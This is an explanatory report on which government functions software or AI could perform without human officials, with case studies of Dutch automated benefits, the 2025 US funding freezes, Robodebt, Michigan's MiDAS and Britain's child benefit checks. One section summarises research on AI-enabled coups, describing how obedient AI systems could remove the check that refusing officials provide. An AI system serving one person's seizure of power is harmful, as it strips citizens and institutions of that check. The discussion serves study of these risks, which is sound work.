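# Which government functions AI could carry out without any human official

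## What does it mean for government to act without a human official?

Governments act on individual people many millions of times a year. They pay pensions, assess taxes, issue permits and fine drivers, and they also arrest, imprison and deport people. For most of the history of the modern state, an official performed each of these acts. An official is a person who holds public authority and acts in its name, such as a benefits clerk, a tax inspector or a police officer. Since the 1960s, computers have taken over a growing share of the work. In parts of some governments, a computer now makes a binding decision from an application or a camera image without anyone reading the file.

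How far government can act without a human official depends largely on whether the act is completed by changing a record or by doing something physical. An agency can stop a benefit by changing an entry in a database, but deporting a man requires people to find him, hold him and put him on a plane.

### The steps of a government act

Most government acts that affect one person follow similar steps. An agency detects a fact, such as a car exceeding the speed limit. It selects which cases to pursue, since it rarely has the staff to pursue them all. Someone or something decides the consequence and, where the law requires it, a person with the right authority approves or signs. The agency then records the result or sends it out as a notice, a payment instruction or a message to another agency. Some acts also require people to carry them out physically. The person affected may resist by filing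 an objection, not paying or not opening the door.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch speeding fines went through this chain very differently before and after a change of law in 1990.

| Step | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A patrol officer notices the car | A camera photographs the licence plate |
| Select | The officer may let the driver off with a warning | The camera registers the violation, whoever is driving |
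| Decide | The officer, and later a prosecutor, weigh the circumstances | Software applies a fixed fine for the excess speed |
| Authorise | A judge imposes the penalty if the driver will not settle | The law allows the penalty without a judge |
| Enter or send | The officer writes a ticket | Police clerks feed in the data and a central agency's computers issue the fine |
| Carry out | The driver pays; in rare cases police come to the door | The driver pays, sometimes after computer-generated reminders |
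| Deal with resistance | Prosecutor, then court | A prosecutor sees the case for the first time if the driver appeals |

Automating traffic fines required a change in the law as well as cameras and computers. Under criminal law, an independent judge had to be available to assess each case, so the legislature first had to move traffic offences into administrative law. A driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing used to have a chance of a lower fine from the prosecutor. By 2002 the law no longer permitted such reductions, and the collection agency had no staff equipped to consider them.

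### Record-based acts and physical acts

A speeding fine is a record-based act, which takes effect when an entry, a payment instruction or a message goes into a computer system. An arrest is a physical act, which takes effect only when someone seizes, holds or moves a person or thing. Many acts begin as one kind and end as the other, as when a driver refuses to pay a fine and a bailiff comes to take the car.

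A scheme devised by the British political scientist Christopher Hood (1947–2025) helps to place the boundary. According to All Souls College's *Christopher Hood Memorial 2025* (2025), he thought of government as a control system made up of directors, detectors and effectors. Page and McLean (2025), in *Christopher Hood*, a memoir for the British Academy, list the four tools that he found in every government. Nodality is the ability to give and receive information, authority is the power to issue binding instructions, treasure is money, and organisation is the ability to instruct one's own employees directly. Each tool can be used for both detecting and effecting. For example, a tax authority uses its legal power to demand a return (detecting) and to impose a bill (effecting).

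Information, authority and money can all work through records. A government informs people by sending a notice, commands them by changing a legal status, and pays or withholds money by issuing or omitting a payment instruction. Organisation is harder to reduce to data. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a short guide from the International Public Policy Association, describes it as a stock of people, skills, land, buildings and technology, which includes the officers, vans and cells that a physical act needs. A government needs that stock to enforce its authority when somebody disobeys. Page and McLean report that Hood expected his scheme to have little practical use beyond making sense of complexity, and this section uses it only for that purpose.

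American administrative law has an older distinction that looks similar, between orders that take effect by themselves and orders that an agency must first ask a court to enforce. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, addressed it in a recommendation, *Judicial Enforcement of Orders of the National Labor Relations Board* (1969). At that time the orders of most major independent regulators became enforceable automatically unless someone challenged them in court, but the labour board had to obtain a court decree even if nobody disputed its order. The background memorandum, ACUS's *Judicial Enforcement of Orders of the NLRB* (1969), quotes the legal scholar Louis Jaffe on the ordinary case, in which an order became final, usually after sixty days, if the party concerned had not asked for review.

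The distinction determines who has to go to court first. If an order takes effect when the agency issues it, the citizen must ask a judge to stop it. If it needs enforcement, the government must go to a judge, who reviews the order before it takes effect. This concerns only the order's legal force, so a deportation order can be final in law while the man it names is still at home.

### Street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracies

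Bovens and Zouridis also follow the Dutch student grants office through three stages, and their names for the stages have become standard.

Until the mid-1960s, officials at the education ministry decided which applicants were gifted enough and poor enough for a scholarship, and how much each would get. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might conclude that the student could pay for his own education. A girl could get less than a boy because she knew how to sew her own clothes. This was a street-level bureaucracy, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over what they give or impose.

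The agency then introduced computers, at first only to store data and print the officers' decisions. But automating one step requires standardising the steps before it, so the officers had less room for judgment. By the early 1980s they could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 specified in detail how to assess applications. From then on, staff typed in the students' forms, and the computer made and printed the decision. An official looked at the application only if the student lodged an objection. In such a screen-level bureaucracy, people still handle individual cases, but mostly by entering data.

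In the late 1990s applicants began to enter their own data, and the typists started to disappear as well. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy. The remaining employees design and maintain the software, manage production, or answer questions and complaints. Bovens and Zouridis describe human involvement in individual cases as full at street level, partial at screen level and absent at system level.

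Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that in 2014 a computer decided 77% of applications for Dutch child benefit, a scheme with just under two million claimants. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged a case as possible fraud or because data were missing, for instance for a child born abroad. A computer also decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns each year. Both systems applied fixed formulas to data, much of it from other agencies, and most people would not call either one artificial intelligence.

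Data from one agency can also start a process at another. When parents register a birth with the municipality, the population register passes the data to the child benefit agency, whose system prepares an application for the parents to check. The decision then goes to another agency, whose computers start preparing a means-tested supplement.

These cases are a poor guide to the future of government as a whole. Bovens and Zouridis point out that this kind of automation suits large, centralised agencies and laws with an if/then structure, which are easy to turn into a decision tree. Laws that tell an officer to weigh several interests against each other are hard to automate this way. Zouridis and colleagues limit their claims to large agencies that make decisions in bulk, and make none about police, courts, schools or social work. The best-documented examples therefore include almost no physical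 acts.

### What "no official" means

In a fully automated decision, no person examines the individual case before the decision takes effect. But legislators still pass the rules, managers approve the system, programmers turn the rules into code, and someone answers the telephone. Some of these people may be contractors' employees rather than officials.

Programmers have a larger role than it may seem, because they have to decide what a vague word in a statute will mean in every case at once. The designers of the Dutch student finance system built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected it. An odd reading of the law in the code affects everyone in the scheme, not just the cases one official handles. Zouridis and colleagues stress that formal authority stays with ministers and senior managers, who oversee the software engineers and must approve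 each new application or link.

Arguments about automation in government often run together three questions: whether software can perform a step, whether it may, and whether it does.

Whether software can perform a step without an official depends on the technology and partly on cost. The child benefit agency left births abroad to civil servants because the data were often not available digitally, or because the legal rules were too complicated or too expensive to write as code. The law determines whether software may perform the step, and in some places it restricts fully automated decisions or requires a particular officer to sign. Legal texts can be misleading about whether software actually performs the step. In the early 1980s, Dutch grants officers were still formally responsible for every application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's answer. An agency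 can also keep its caseworkers even when it has capable software and legal permission to use it.

### An invented case

Suppose that Ana works in a country whose agencies share data much as the Dutch ones do. Her visa runs out on 1 March and she stays. On 2 March the border system has a record of her entry but no exit or pending application, so it adds her name to a list. A rule in the software picks out everyone who has overstayed by more than thirty days. On 1 April her work permit changes from "valid" to "revoked", and her employer's next routine check finds that it is no longer valid. The housing benefit agency's computers read the same permit record that night and end her allowance. A tax refund due on Friday never arrives because the payment file omits her name. She receives a letter saying that she may object.

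No official has looked at Ana's case. The software has detected, selected and decided, and if the law required a signature, one approval may have covered the whole list. Ana has lost her permit, her benefit and her refund, but she is still in her flat. If the government wants her out of the country, somebody must check that she lives at the address, go there, get her to come out or go in after her, drive her to an airport and see her onto an aircraft. At present this takes people; whether robots could ever do it is a separate question. Processing a hundred thousand names takes a database hardly more work than processing one, but a hundred thousand visits take roughly a hundred thousand times as much work as one visit. Ana may also decide to leave without a visit, because the database entries have left her without wages or rent money.

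Suppose Ana did have an extension, but it was in a database the border system did not read. Every step after the first was then wrong, and Ana was the first person to find out. Correcting the entry may take longer than making it did. Zouridis and colleagues found that the Dutch systems had trouble applying corrections retroactively. Some withdrawn decisions could not be deleted, and the only remedy was to add a note that the entry was inaccurate.

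### Officials who refuse

Ana's case also lacks anyone who could have declined to act. Several writers regard this as the most important consequence of automation.

The law professor Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that American presidents have always been constrained mainly by practical limits, not constitutional ones. A president sits above nearly three million employees and cannot know what they are all doing. Career civil servants delay instructions, misinterpret them, quietly resist them or never learn what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened. Rozenshtein expects AI to remove this limit, since software could apply a president's known preferences to every memo and decision. He gives the example of a system at the Department of Homeland Security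 that identifies every visa overstay and generates an enforcement action for each. In his scenario, officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, still carry out the orders but have no say in choosing cases or deciding what to do about them. He adds that Congress wrote harsh penalties on the assumption that agencies would pass over minor cases, so full enforcement would punish more severely than Congress intended.

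*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) gives legal, moral and political reasons why a human subordinate might resist an order that software would carry out. The law protects federal employees from punishment at work if they refuse to break it, and those who do break it may face prosecution under a later president. Employees also have their own moral and political commitments. An AI system has none of these incentives by default, and the paper predicts that developers will optimise it for obedience unless the law demands otherwise.

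Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, takes the argument furthest. Its paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the premise that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, and argues that a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person would end that need. The scenario assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when the paper was written. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* applies the same reasoning to everyday checks on power. It cites the South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, which it says probably prevented something worse. This is only one case, and it involves soldiers, whose refusal is easy to see. In work based on records, officials may have lost the chance to refuse long ago. After 1986, for example, the Dutch grants agency's computer decided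 ordinary applications without any official being involved.

The opposing argument is that an official who can stall an unlawful order can also stall a lawful one that voters chose, and that most of officials' daily work involves neither a coup nor a scandal. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that giving a president more power to carry out his programme would bring significant benefits, and that reasonable people disagree about how much bureaucratic friction is a proper check. Rozenshtein, who suggests that friction may be "a feature, not a bug", also expects AI to make service faster and less biased. The Dutch record supports both expectations. Zouridis and colleagues conclude that automation made the big agencies quicker and more equitable, and that individual officials' prejudices no longer affected who received a benefit. The grants officers of the 1960s could refuse an unjust instruction,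 but some used that freedom to give girls less money.

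## How does government pay or withhold money, and who has to act?

In the invented case, Ana lost her tax refund because a payment file omitted her name. Real public payments also depend on an entry in a file, but many people have to act before that entry can exist. US federal grants show all the steps in this process, and since 2025 they have also shown how quickly a government can interrupt it.

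### From Congress to the recipient's bank account

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) awarded $500,000 to the Childhood Lead Action Project, a nonprofit that works against lead poisoning in Rhode Island, for a multiyear campaign in Providence. Judge Mary McElroy describes the grant in an opinion that accompanies the Department of Agriculture's *Defendants' Status Report Regarding Preliminary Injunction and Request for Clarification* (2025), a court filing on behalf of several agencies. The group began to draw the money in December 2024 and January 2025.

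*Understanding Federal Agency Grant Disbursement, Payment Processes, and "Freezes"* (2025), a short Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, describes four steps that come before a draw of this kind. Congress appropriates money for a programme. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, then apportions it, which means releasing it to the agency and setting the period in which the agency may commit it. The agency allots the money among its programmes, usually invites applications, and picks the recipients. Finally, it obligates the money, generally by signing an agreement with the recipient. The government is then legally committed to pay.

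In most programmes the recipient spends its own money first and then asks the government to pay it back. This request, called a drawdown, goes through a payment management system, the software agencies use to receive and pay such requests. The federal government has seven main systems. Several agencies share two of them, and the departments of Education, Transportation, Defense and Housing and the National Science Foundation each have their own.

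| Step | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | Congress votes the money | People |
| Apportionment | OMB releases it to the agency | People |
| Allotment | The agency divides it among programmes | People |
| Obligation | The agency and the recipient sign an agreement | People on both sides |
| Drawdown request | The recipient asks for its costs | The recipient's staff, through an online portal |
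| Processing | The system compares the request with the award | Mostly software; agency staff if the recipient is under manual review |
| Certification | An official attests that the payment is lawful | A person, often for a large batch |
| Disbursement | The money goes to the recipient's bank | Software, under a disbursing official's authority |

Once the agreement exists, nobody normally reconsiders whether the recipient should get the money. In the Automated Standard Application for Payments, a shared Treasury system, an agency authorises a balance for each recipient in advance and the recipient draws against it. The officials who decided to fund the recipient may have moved to other jobs by the final payment.

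### The officers who answer for a payment

Federal law still requires particular people to act before the government pays. Under section 3325 of title 31 of the US Code, a disbursing official may pay only on a voucher certified by the head of the agency or by an employee with written authority. For most agencies, the disbursing official works at the Treasury. This official checks that the voucher is in proper form, certified, and correctly calculated from the facts given. The certifying officer in the agency is mainly responsible for determining whether the payment is lawful.

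Section 3528 makes the certifying officer responsible for the facts on the voucher, the arithmetic and the legality of the payment. An officer who certifies an illegal or incorrect payment may have to repay the money personally. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, can lift this liability if the officer relied on official records and could not have found the error with reasonable care. The head of GAO can also lift it if the officer acted in good faith, no statute specifically prohibited the payment, and the government received something of value for it. An officer with doubts may ask GAO for a ruling before certifying.

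Congress wrote these rules for officers who could read the paperwork themselves. The Treasury now makes more than a billion payments a year, and GAO has accepted for decades that a certifying officer cannot examine each one. Its guidance lets an officer rely on an automated system if the agency has tested the system's controls, reviews them regularly and gives the officer the results. Section 3521 also lets agencies examine a statistical sample of smaller vouchers, and protects an officer who certifies the unexamined ones in good faith. Software can therefore do nearly all the checking. A person must still certify the payments, but may be vouching for the system more than for any particular payment.

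Under section 3528, an officer can owe the government money for a payment that should not have gone out, but not for failing to certify a lawful one. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which limits the executive's power to withhold money that Congress has voted, contains no personal penalty either. An officer who is unsure whether a payment is lawful, and who thinks only of her own position, will therefore withhold it.

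### Three levels at which payments can stop

The Congressional Research Service distinguishes pauses that affect a whole payment management system, one programme or a single recipient.

Pauses of a whole system are usually short and have a routine cause, such as a review of the documents that recipients must supply or the data fields they must fill in. An agency may also stop drawdowns for one programme while its staff enter a new limit on some type of cost. It must eventually switch the system back on or process requests by hand, because OMB's rules require it to settle the accounts of each grant at the end. If an agency is worried about fraud or waste by a single recipient, it can suspend that recipient's access to the automated system and have its staff review every request. This arrangement may last as long as the grant.

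Since 2025 the Trump administration has withheld money for whole programmes and for a single project. In July 2025 a group of states sued over $6.8 billion for education programmes, and the administration agreed in late August to release the full balance, as Law360's *State of California et al v. McMahon et al* records. In January 2026 five states sued over $10 billion for childcare and other help to poor families, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Administration for Children and Families*. *Federal court rules against Trump on Gateway funding* (Figueroa Hernandez, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge permanently barred the administration from freezing funds for the $16 billion Gateway rail tunnel.

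A pause does not necessarily change the terms of a grant, so the government may still owe every dollar. But the agency can use the time to consider whether to amend or end the grant. Ending it requires a separate legal ground. Larson reports in *States win suit over Trump administration termination of grants* that Judge Indira Talwani ruled in July 2026 that the government could not cancel existing grants because they did not match priorities it adopted later. Government staff have used a chatbot to help select grants for termination, whereas a general freeze requires no selection.

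### The 2025 funding freeze

The largest freeze so far began on 20 January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, when he ordered agencies to pause payments under two Biden-era laws, the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act and the Inflation Reduction Act. On 27 January, OMB went much further in memorandum M-25-13, ordering agencies to pause new awards and payments on existing ones wherever the president's recent orders might be relevant. *Court Upholds Block on Trump Admin's Sweeping Funding Freeze* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, puts the money at stake at up to $3 trillion.

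According to the appeals court's later ruling, the First Circuit's *State of New York v. Trump*, agencies had to stop the money by 5 p.m. on 28 January, one day after the memorandum. They also received a spreadsheet of more than 2,500 funding lines, with questions such as whether a statute required the payments. They had until 7 February to complete it, ten days after the money was supposed to stop. OMB said that benefits going directly to individuals, such as Social Security, were exempt, but the spreadsheet included some programmes of that type, including one that provides food for mothers and infants.

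Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued in Rhode Island on 28 January. OMB withdrew the memorandum the next day and argued that this ended the case. But the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, had announced that the freeze itself remained. State officials reported that expected money had not arrived and that they could not get into grant portals. An EPA official wrote in an email that the agency was still working to carry out the memorandum.

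On 31 January Judge John McConnell issued a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that keeps things as they are until a judge can hear both sides. He barred the agencies from blocking the states' access to money already awarded, unless the relevant statute, regulation or grant terms allowed it. The states soon presented evidence that some payments were still held up, and the government answered that it was trying to root out fraud. McConnell rejected that explanation in a 10 February order in *State of New York v. Trump*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island, writing that the freezes came from a blanket instruction and not from any specific finding of fraud. He ordered the agencies to restore the funds immediately and remove any administrative, operational or technical obstacle to doing so. On 6 March he replaced the emergency order with a preliminary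 injunction, which binds the parties while the case is being decided.

The dispute then turned to payments that people, not software, were holding up. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told the court that it had no freeze and that its payments were late because staff were reviewing requests by hand to make sure they followed the rules. On 4 April, McConnell concluded from the timing of the policy and memoranda by FEMA's leaders that the review was instead a way of carrying out a presidential order. The order sought to deny federal money to "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. McConnell told FEMA to end the manual review, and on 14 April he refused to reconsider.

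Whether a human in the loop, a person who must approve a system's action before it happens, protects anyone depends on what happens to the case while it waits. Advocates usually present the arrangement as a protection for the citizen, and it does protect a person facing deportation when the official is slow to approve it. At FEMA, however, human approval delayed disaster grants, which hurts states that have already spent the money, and the states went to court to end the requirement.

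People ordered these freezes, and software carried them out. The president signed the orders, OMB's leaders wrote the memoranda, and agency officials passed on the instructions. Payment systems then blocked the money. During the same weeks, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency gained access to Treasury payment systems. None of this required AI, and grant portals had worked in much the same way for years.

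### The Supreme Court sends claims for money elsewhere

On the day of the first FEMA order, the Supreme Court made it harder for a judge in McConnell's position to restart payments. The difficulty comes from an old rule that nobody can sue the United States without its consent, which Congress has given through separate laws for different kinds of claims. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies must act, people can ask an ordinary federal court to set aside an unlawful decision, but they cannot claim damages. Under the Tucker Act, most claims for more than $10,000 on a contract with the government go to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court in Washington.

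In *Department of Education v. California*, several states challenged the termination of education grants, and a district judge ordered the department to keep paying. The Supreme Court suspended that order on 4 April 2025. It thought the government would likely show that a district judge could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce a contractual promise to pay. In August 2025 the Court applied the same reasoning to research grants in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. Both were emergency rulings on the likely outcome, made before the cases were finished. In the second, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a district court may strike down the policy that led an agency to stop paying, but that doing so does not necessarily undo each decision made under it. Lower courts have since relied on this distinction.

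The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, applied this line to the Rhode Island case on 16 March 2026. It upheld the ban on the freeze because OMB and the agencies had probably acted arbitrarily by ignoring the states' reliance on money the government had already committed. The states had filed more than a thousand pages on the harm they faced, and the government had filed no evidence that anyone had considered it. The government argued that the memorandum applied only "to the extent permissible by law", but the judges accepted McConnell's finding that this phrase made no difference in practice, since agencies had a single day to work out which of thousands of payments the law required. The judges did strike out the paragraph of the injunction that ordered agencies to release the withheld money under grants and contracts. They left the FEMA orders in place because McConnell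 had told FEMA to stop a practice, not to pay a particular sum.

The same court reached a similar result on 7 August 2026 in the case over the infrastructure and climate money, in which the Childhood Lead Action Project was one of six plaintiffs. Chief Judge Barron (2026), in *Woonasquatucket River Watershed Council v. U.S. Department of Agriculture*, agreed with the lower court that OMB had adopted a policy of "freeze first, ask questions later". The agencies may not withhold awards merely because the money comes from one of the two laws, but they may still pause an individual award for a reason the law allows. As in the states' case, the court removed the command to resume payment.

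Barron also let the ban protect grant recipients who had not sued. The government argued that a court should help only the parties in front of it, relying on a 2025 Supreme Court decision restricting nationwide injunctions. Barron found that the lower court had used a separate power, in section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act, to preserve people's rights during a case. He ruled only on the arguments the government had made. The order's breadth matters because OMB had stopped payments to thousands of recipients with one memorandum, and under the government's approach each of them would have needed to join a lawsuit to benefit.

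The states' case is close to its end. On 19 August 2026 the government told the district court that it no longer contested the merits of the states' claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *OMB Funding Freeze Memo*. The government also promised to propose a final judgment. The court then scheduled written arguments through 13 November 2026, so the case had no final judgment at the beginning of October.

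A recipient that wants to end the freeze and get its money may therefore need two lawsuits, and the second, for the money, can be slow. In *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. US* (Moore, 2026), more than three hundred restaurants and other businesses sought unpaid grants from a pandemic relief fund that Congress had created in 2021. In February 2026, the appeals court decided only that their case could continue in the Court of Federal Claims. Some groups may be unable to bring the second lawsuit. The nonprofits in the *Woonasquatucket* case pointed out that several of them received federal money through a state or another organisation, and so had no contract with the federal government. Barron replied that this probably did not expand what a district court could order.

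### The foreign-aid freeze

Another order of 20 January 2025 paused development aid for ninety days. Companies and charities working for the US Agency for International Development (USAID) stopped receiving money, including for work they had already done. Judge Amir Ali in Washington issued a temporary restraining order on 13 February. When the payments did not resume, he gave the government until the end of 26 February, about a day and a half, to pay for work completed before the restraining order.

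No question of feasibility had arisen when the government stopped the payments, but it told the Supreme Court that it could not process them in the time allowed. It put the bill at nearly $2 billion. On 5 March the Court refused, by five votes to four, to set Ali's order aside. The deadline had passed by then, so the Court instructed him to clarify what the government had to do, taking into account how quickly it could feasibly do so.

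The later part of the dispute concerned money that the government had not yet committed to anyone. An appropriation usually has an expiry date, after which the agency can make no new commitments with it. In September 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the administration to withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that was due to expire on the 30th. The administration had asked Congress to cancel the money, but it would lapse on that date whether or not Congress agreed.

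### Is withholding easier than paying?

These cases suggest that it is easier to stop a payment than to make one. A payment goes out only if every step works, so one closed account or unsigned batch is enough to stop it. If a payment needs eight steps, somebody who wants to stop it can do so at any of them. Even if everybody wants the money to arrive, and each step independently works 99% of the time, it will arrive only about 92% of the time.

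In *Woonasquatucket*, McElroy issued an injunction on 15 April 2025 ordering five agencies to resume payments and notify every recipient. OMB's lawyer sent out instructions the next day. By then three agencies had issued their notices, and the defendants reported in a filing that all five were still "actively working through the process" of restarting payments. The Department of Energy had been able to stop paying its grant recipients as a group, but it said it had no means of contacting them all at once. The filing shows that a restart involved several separate tasks, though one day is too short a time to prove that the agencies were slow.

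There are good reasons to build payment systems this way. The government argued in both Rhode Island cases that it might never recover money it had paid out by mistake, and the certifying officer is personally liable because of the same concern. A delayed payment can still be made later. The First Circuit answered that delay causes harm that later payment cannot repair, such as closed childcare centres, laid-off staff and interrupted health care. In *Department of Education v. California*, by contrast, the states had told the courts they could afford to keep their programmes going, and the Supreme Court counted this against them.

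OMB could not close all the payment systems itself, however. It had to send instructions to the agencies, and each agency then imposed its own freeze. In principle, officials could have refused at that point, much as Rozenshtein describes in his account of how civil servants hold presidents back, but the First Circuit found that agencies had consistently followed what they understood to be an order to freeze. An official can block an arrest or a payment by doing nothing, but doing nothing during a freeze leaves grant recipients unpaid. She can do little to stop the freeze unless she controls the account and is willing to release the money against instructions.

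The asymmetry is also weaker for payments that run on a schedule. A grant recipient has to request each payment, so a system that ignores requests pays nothing. A state pension goes out every month without a new request, even if everyone in the office does nothing, and someone has to make an entry to stop it.

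## Can software end a benefit or create a debt without a caseworker?

Software can stop a regular benefit, and several governments have let it do so for thousands of people. Some have also let software work out that a person owes money and send the bill. The best evidence comes from failures, because courts and official inquiries have mostly examined schemes that went wrong.

### A debt created by averaging

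From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. It compared the income people reported each fortnight while on benefits with the annual income in their tax records. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the scheme issued a debt notice "without human oversight", according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax record showed only a total for the year. The scheme therefore used income averaging, which spreads a person's earnings evenly over the period.

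Suppose, under simplified rules, that a person on benefit can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and that each dollar above this reduces it by 50 cents. A warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, earning nothing. She reports this correctly and owes nothing.

Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including those in which she had no work, and the calculation then runs as follows:

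- Income above the free area: A$1,000 − A$150 = A$850
- Supposed overpayment per fortnight: A$850 × 0.50 = A$425
- Supposed debt for 13 fortnights on benefit: A$425 × 13 = A$5,525

She now has a bill for more than a fifth of her annual earnings. If she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it while on benefit, the same sum would have been a real debt. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings but fails for people who move in and out of work, who are the most likely to claim unemployment benefit for part of a year.

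Under the older method, officers asked employers for pay records before they raised a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to get the records themselves. Some debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview held by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. A person might therefore need payslips from five or more years earlier. Catherine Holmes, who led the official inquiry, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

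Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). The Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

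The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late November 2019, 52 months after it began. According to the summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The New Daily puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of this was refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

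### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' records with their employers' and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records showed a discrepancy. The agency posted many of these questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using when they found work. A claimant who did not reply within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The agency then stopped any benefits and demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. MiDAS also spread wages evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year. A federal appeals court described these practices in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019).

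Fraud requires intent, which an investigator would normally have to establish. MiDAS inferred it from a ticked box or from silence.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years. It reversed about 85% of the roughly 40,000 that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly what the staff contributed. But it suggests that staff involvement helped and that many wrong findings still got through.

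Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August. The federal case ended in a settlement. In a separate lawsuit for damages, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that the claimants could seek money from the state for a violation of their constitutional rights. Michigan then agreed to pay $20 million, nearly nine years after the system's launch.

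### Formulas for home care

Arkansas and Idaho pay for home care for people with serious disabilities, and both used software to set the amount of each person's benefit. Human assessors in both states still asked people about their condition. In Arkansas, nurses had also used their own judgment to decide how many hours of help each person needed. From 2016, an algorithm sorted people into groups by their answers, and the group determined the hours. Idaho used a formula to set each person's annual care budget.

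Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, write that some people with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia or multiple sclerosis lost 20% to 50% of their care. Their commentary opposes handing government decisions to AI. Nobody has established an overall error rate for either state, partly because nobody can say exactly how many hours of care a given person should get.

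The courts dealt with the two systems on different grounds. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method because the state had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the rule. A trial judge struck the rule down the following year. The ruling did not depend on the quality of the algorithm. In Idaho, a federal judge examined the formula itself in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The state had thrown out most of the records it had collected to build the formula because they were unreliable. After blocking cuts while the case was running, the judge held in 2016 that the formula was so arbitrary that it violated the constitutional right to due process. Idaho, which had at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, agreed in a settlement to develop a new one.

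### Two affairs in which caseworkers did much of the work

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is often listed as an algorithmic disaster. It involved a self-learning system, but the system had a narrower role than Ramos and Stojmenova Duh suggest. They attribute the affair to the system, which they say wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of fraud, and they write that the authorities took more than 2,000 children into care.

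From 2013, the benefits branch of the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on earlier cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, with nationality as one of the factors. Employees examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, demanded documents, stopped payments and ordered parents to repay. Fraud teams also investigated whole childminding agencies and cut off the parents who used them, sometimes without looking at each family's file. The software chose some of the people to investigate, but caseworkers did nearly everything that followed.

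The way officials and judges read the law at the time made this worse. A parent who lacked proof of payment for even a small part of her childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, about six years after the model came into use. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, civil servants and judges, and the government resigned the next month. The state then offered affected parents a flat payment of €30,000, with more for those who could show greater losses.

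Staff took part in the decisions in Britain in 2025, too. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. A parent may have no contact with HMRC between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so a family that moves abroad without reporting it can keep receiving money for years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these families by matching its records with airline passenger data from the Home Office, the interior ministry.

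HMRC tested the method in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff checked payroll records and removed people who were evidently still working in Britain. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries, and 61% of the claimants investigated were ineligible.

The experienced staff were not available for the full launch in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary workers. It decided that the payroll check was too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. The data now covered five years of absences instead of one, a change that HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the launch. As in the trial, HMRC suspended each payment before writing to ask for proof of residence.

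The passenger data recorded plans to travel, so people who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family missed its flight because a child had a seizure at the departure gate. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin had no return flight into the United Kingdom. In some records, a family appeared to have emigrated before the birth of the child it was claiming for.

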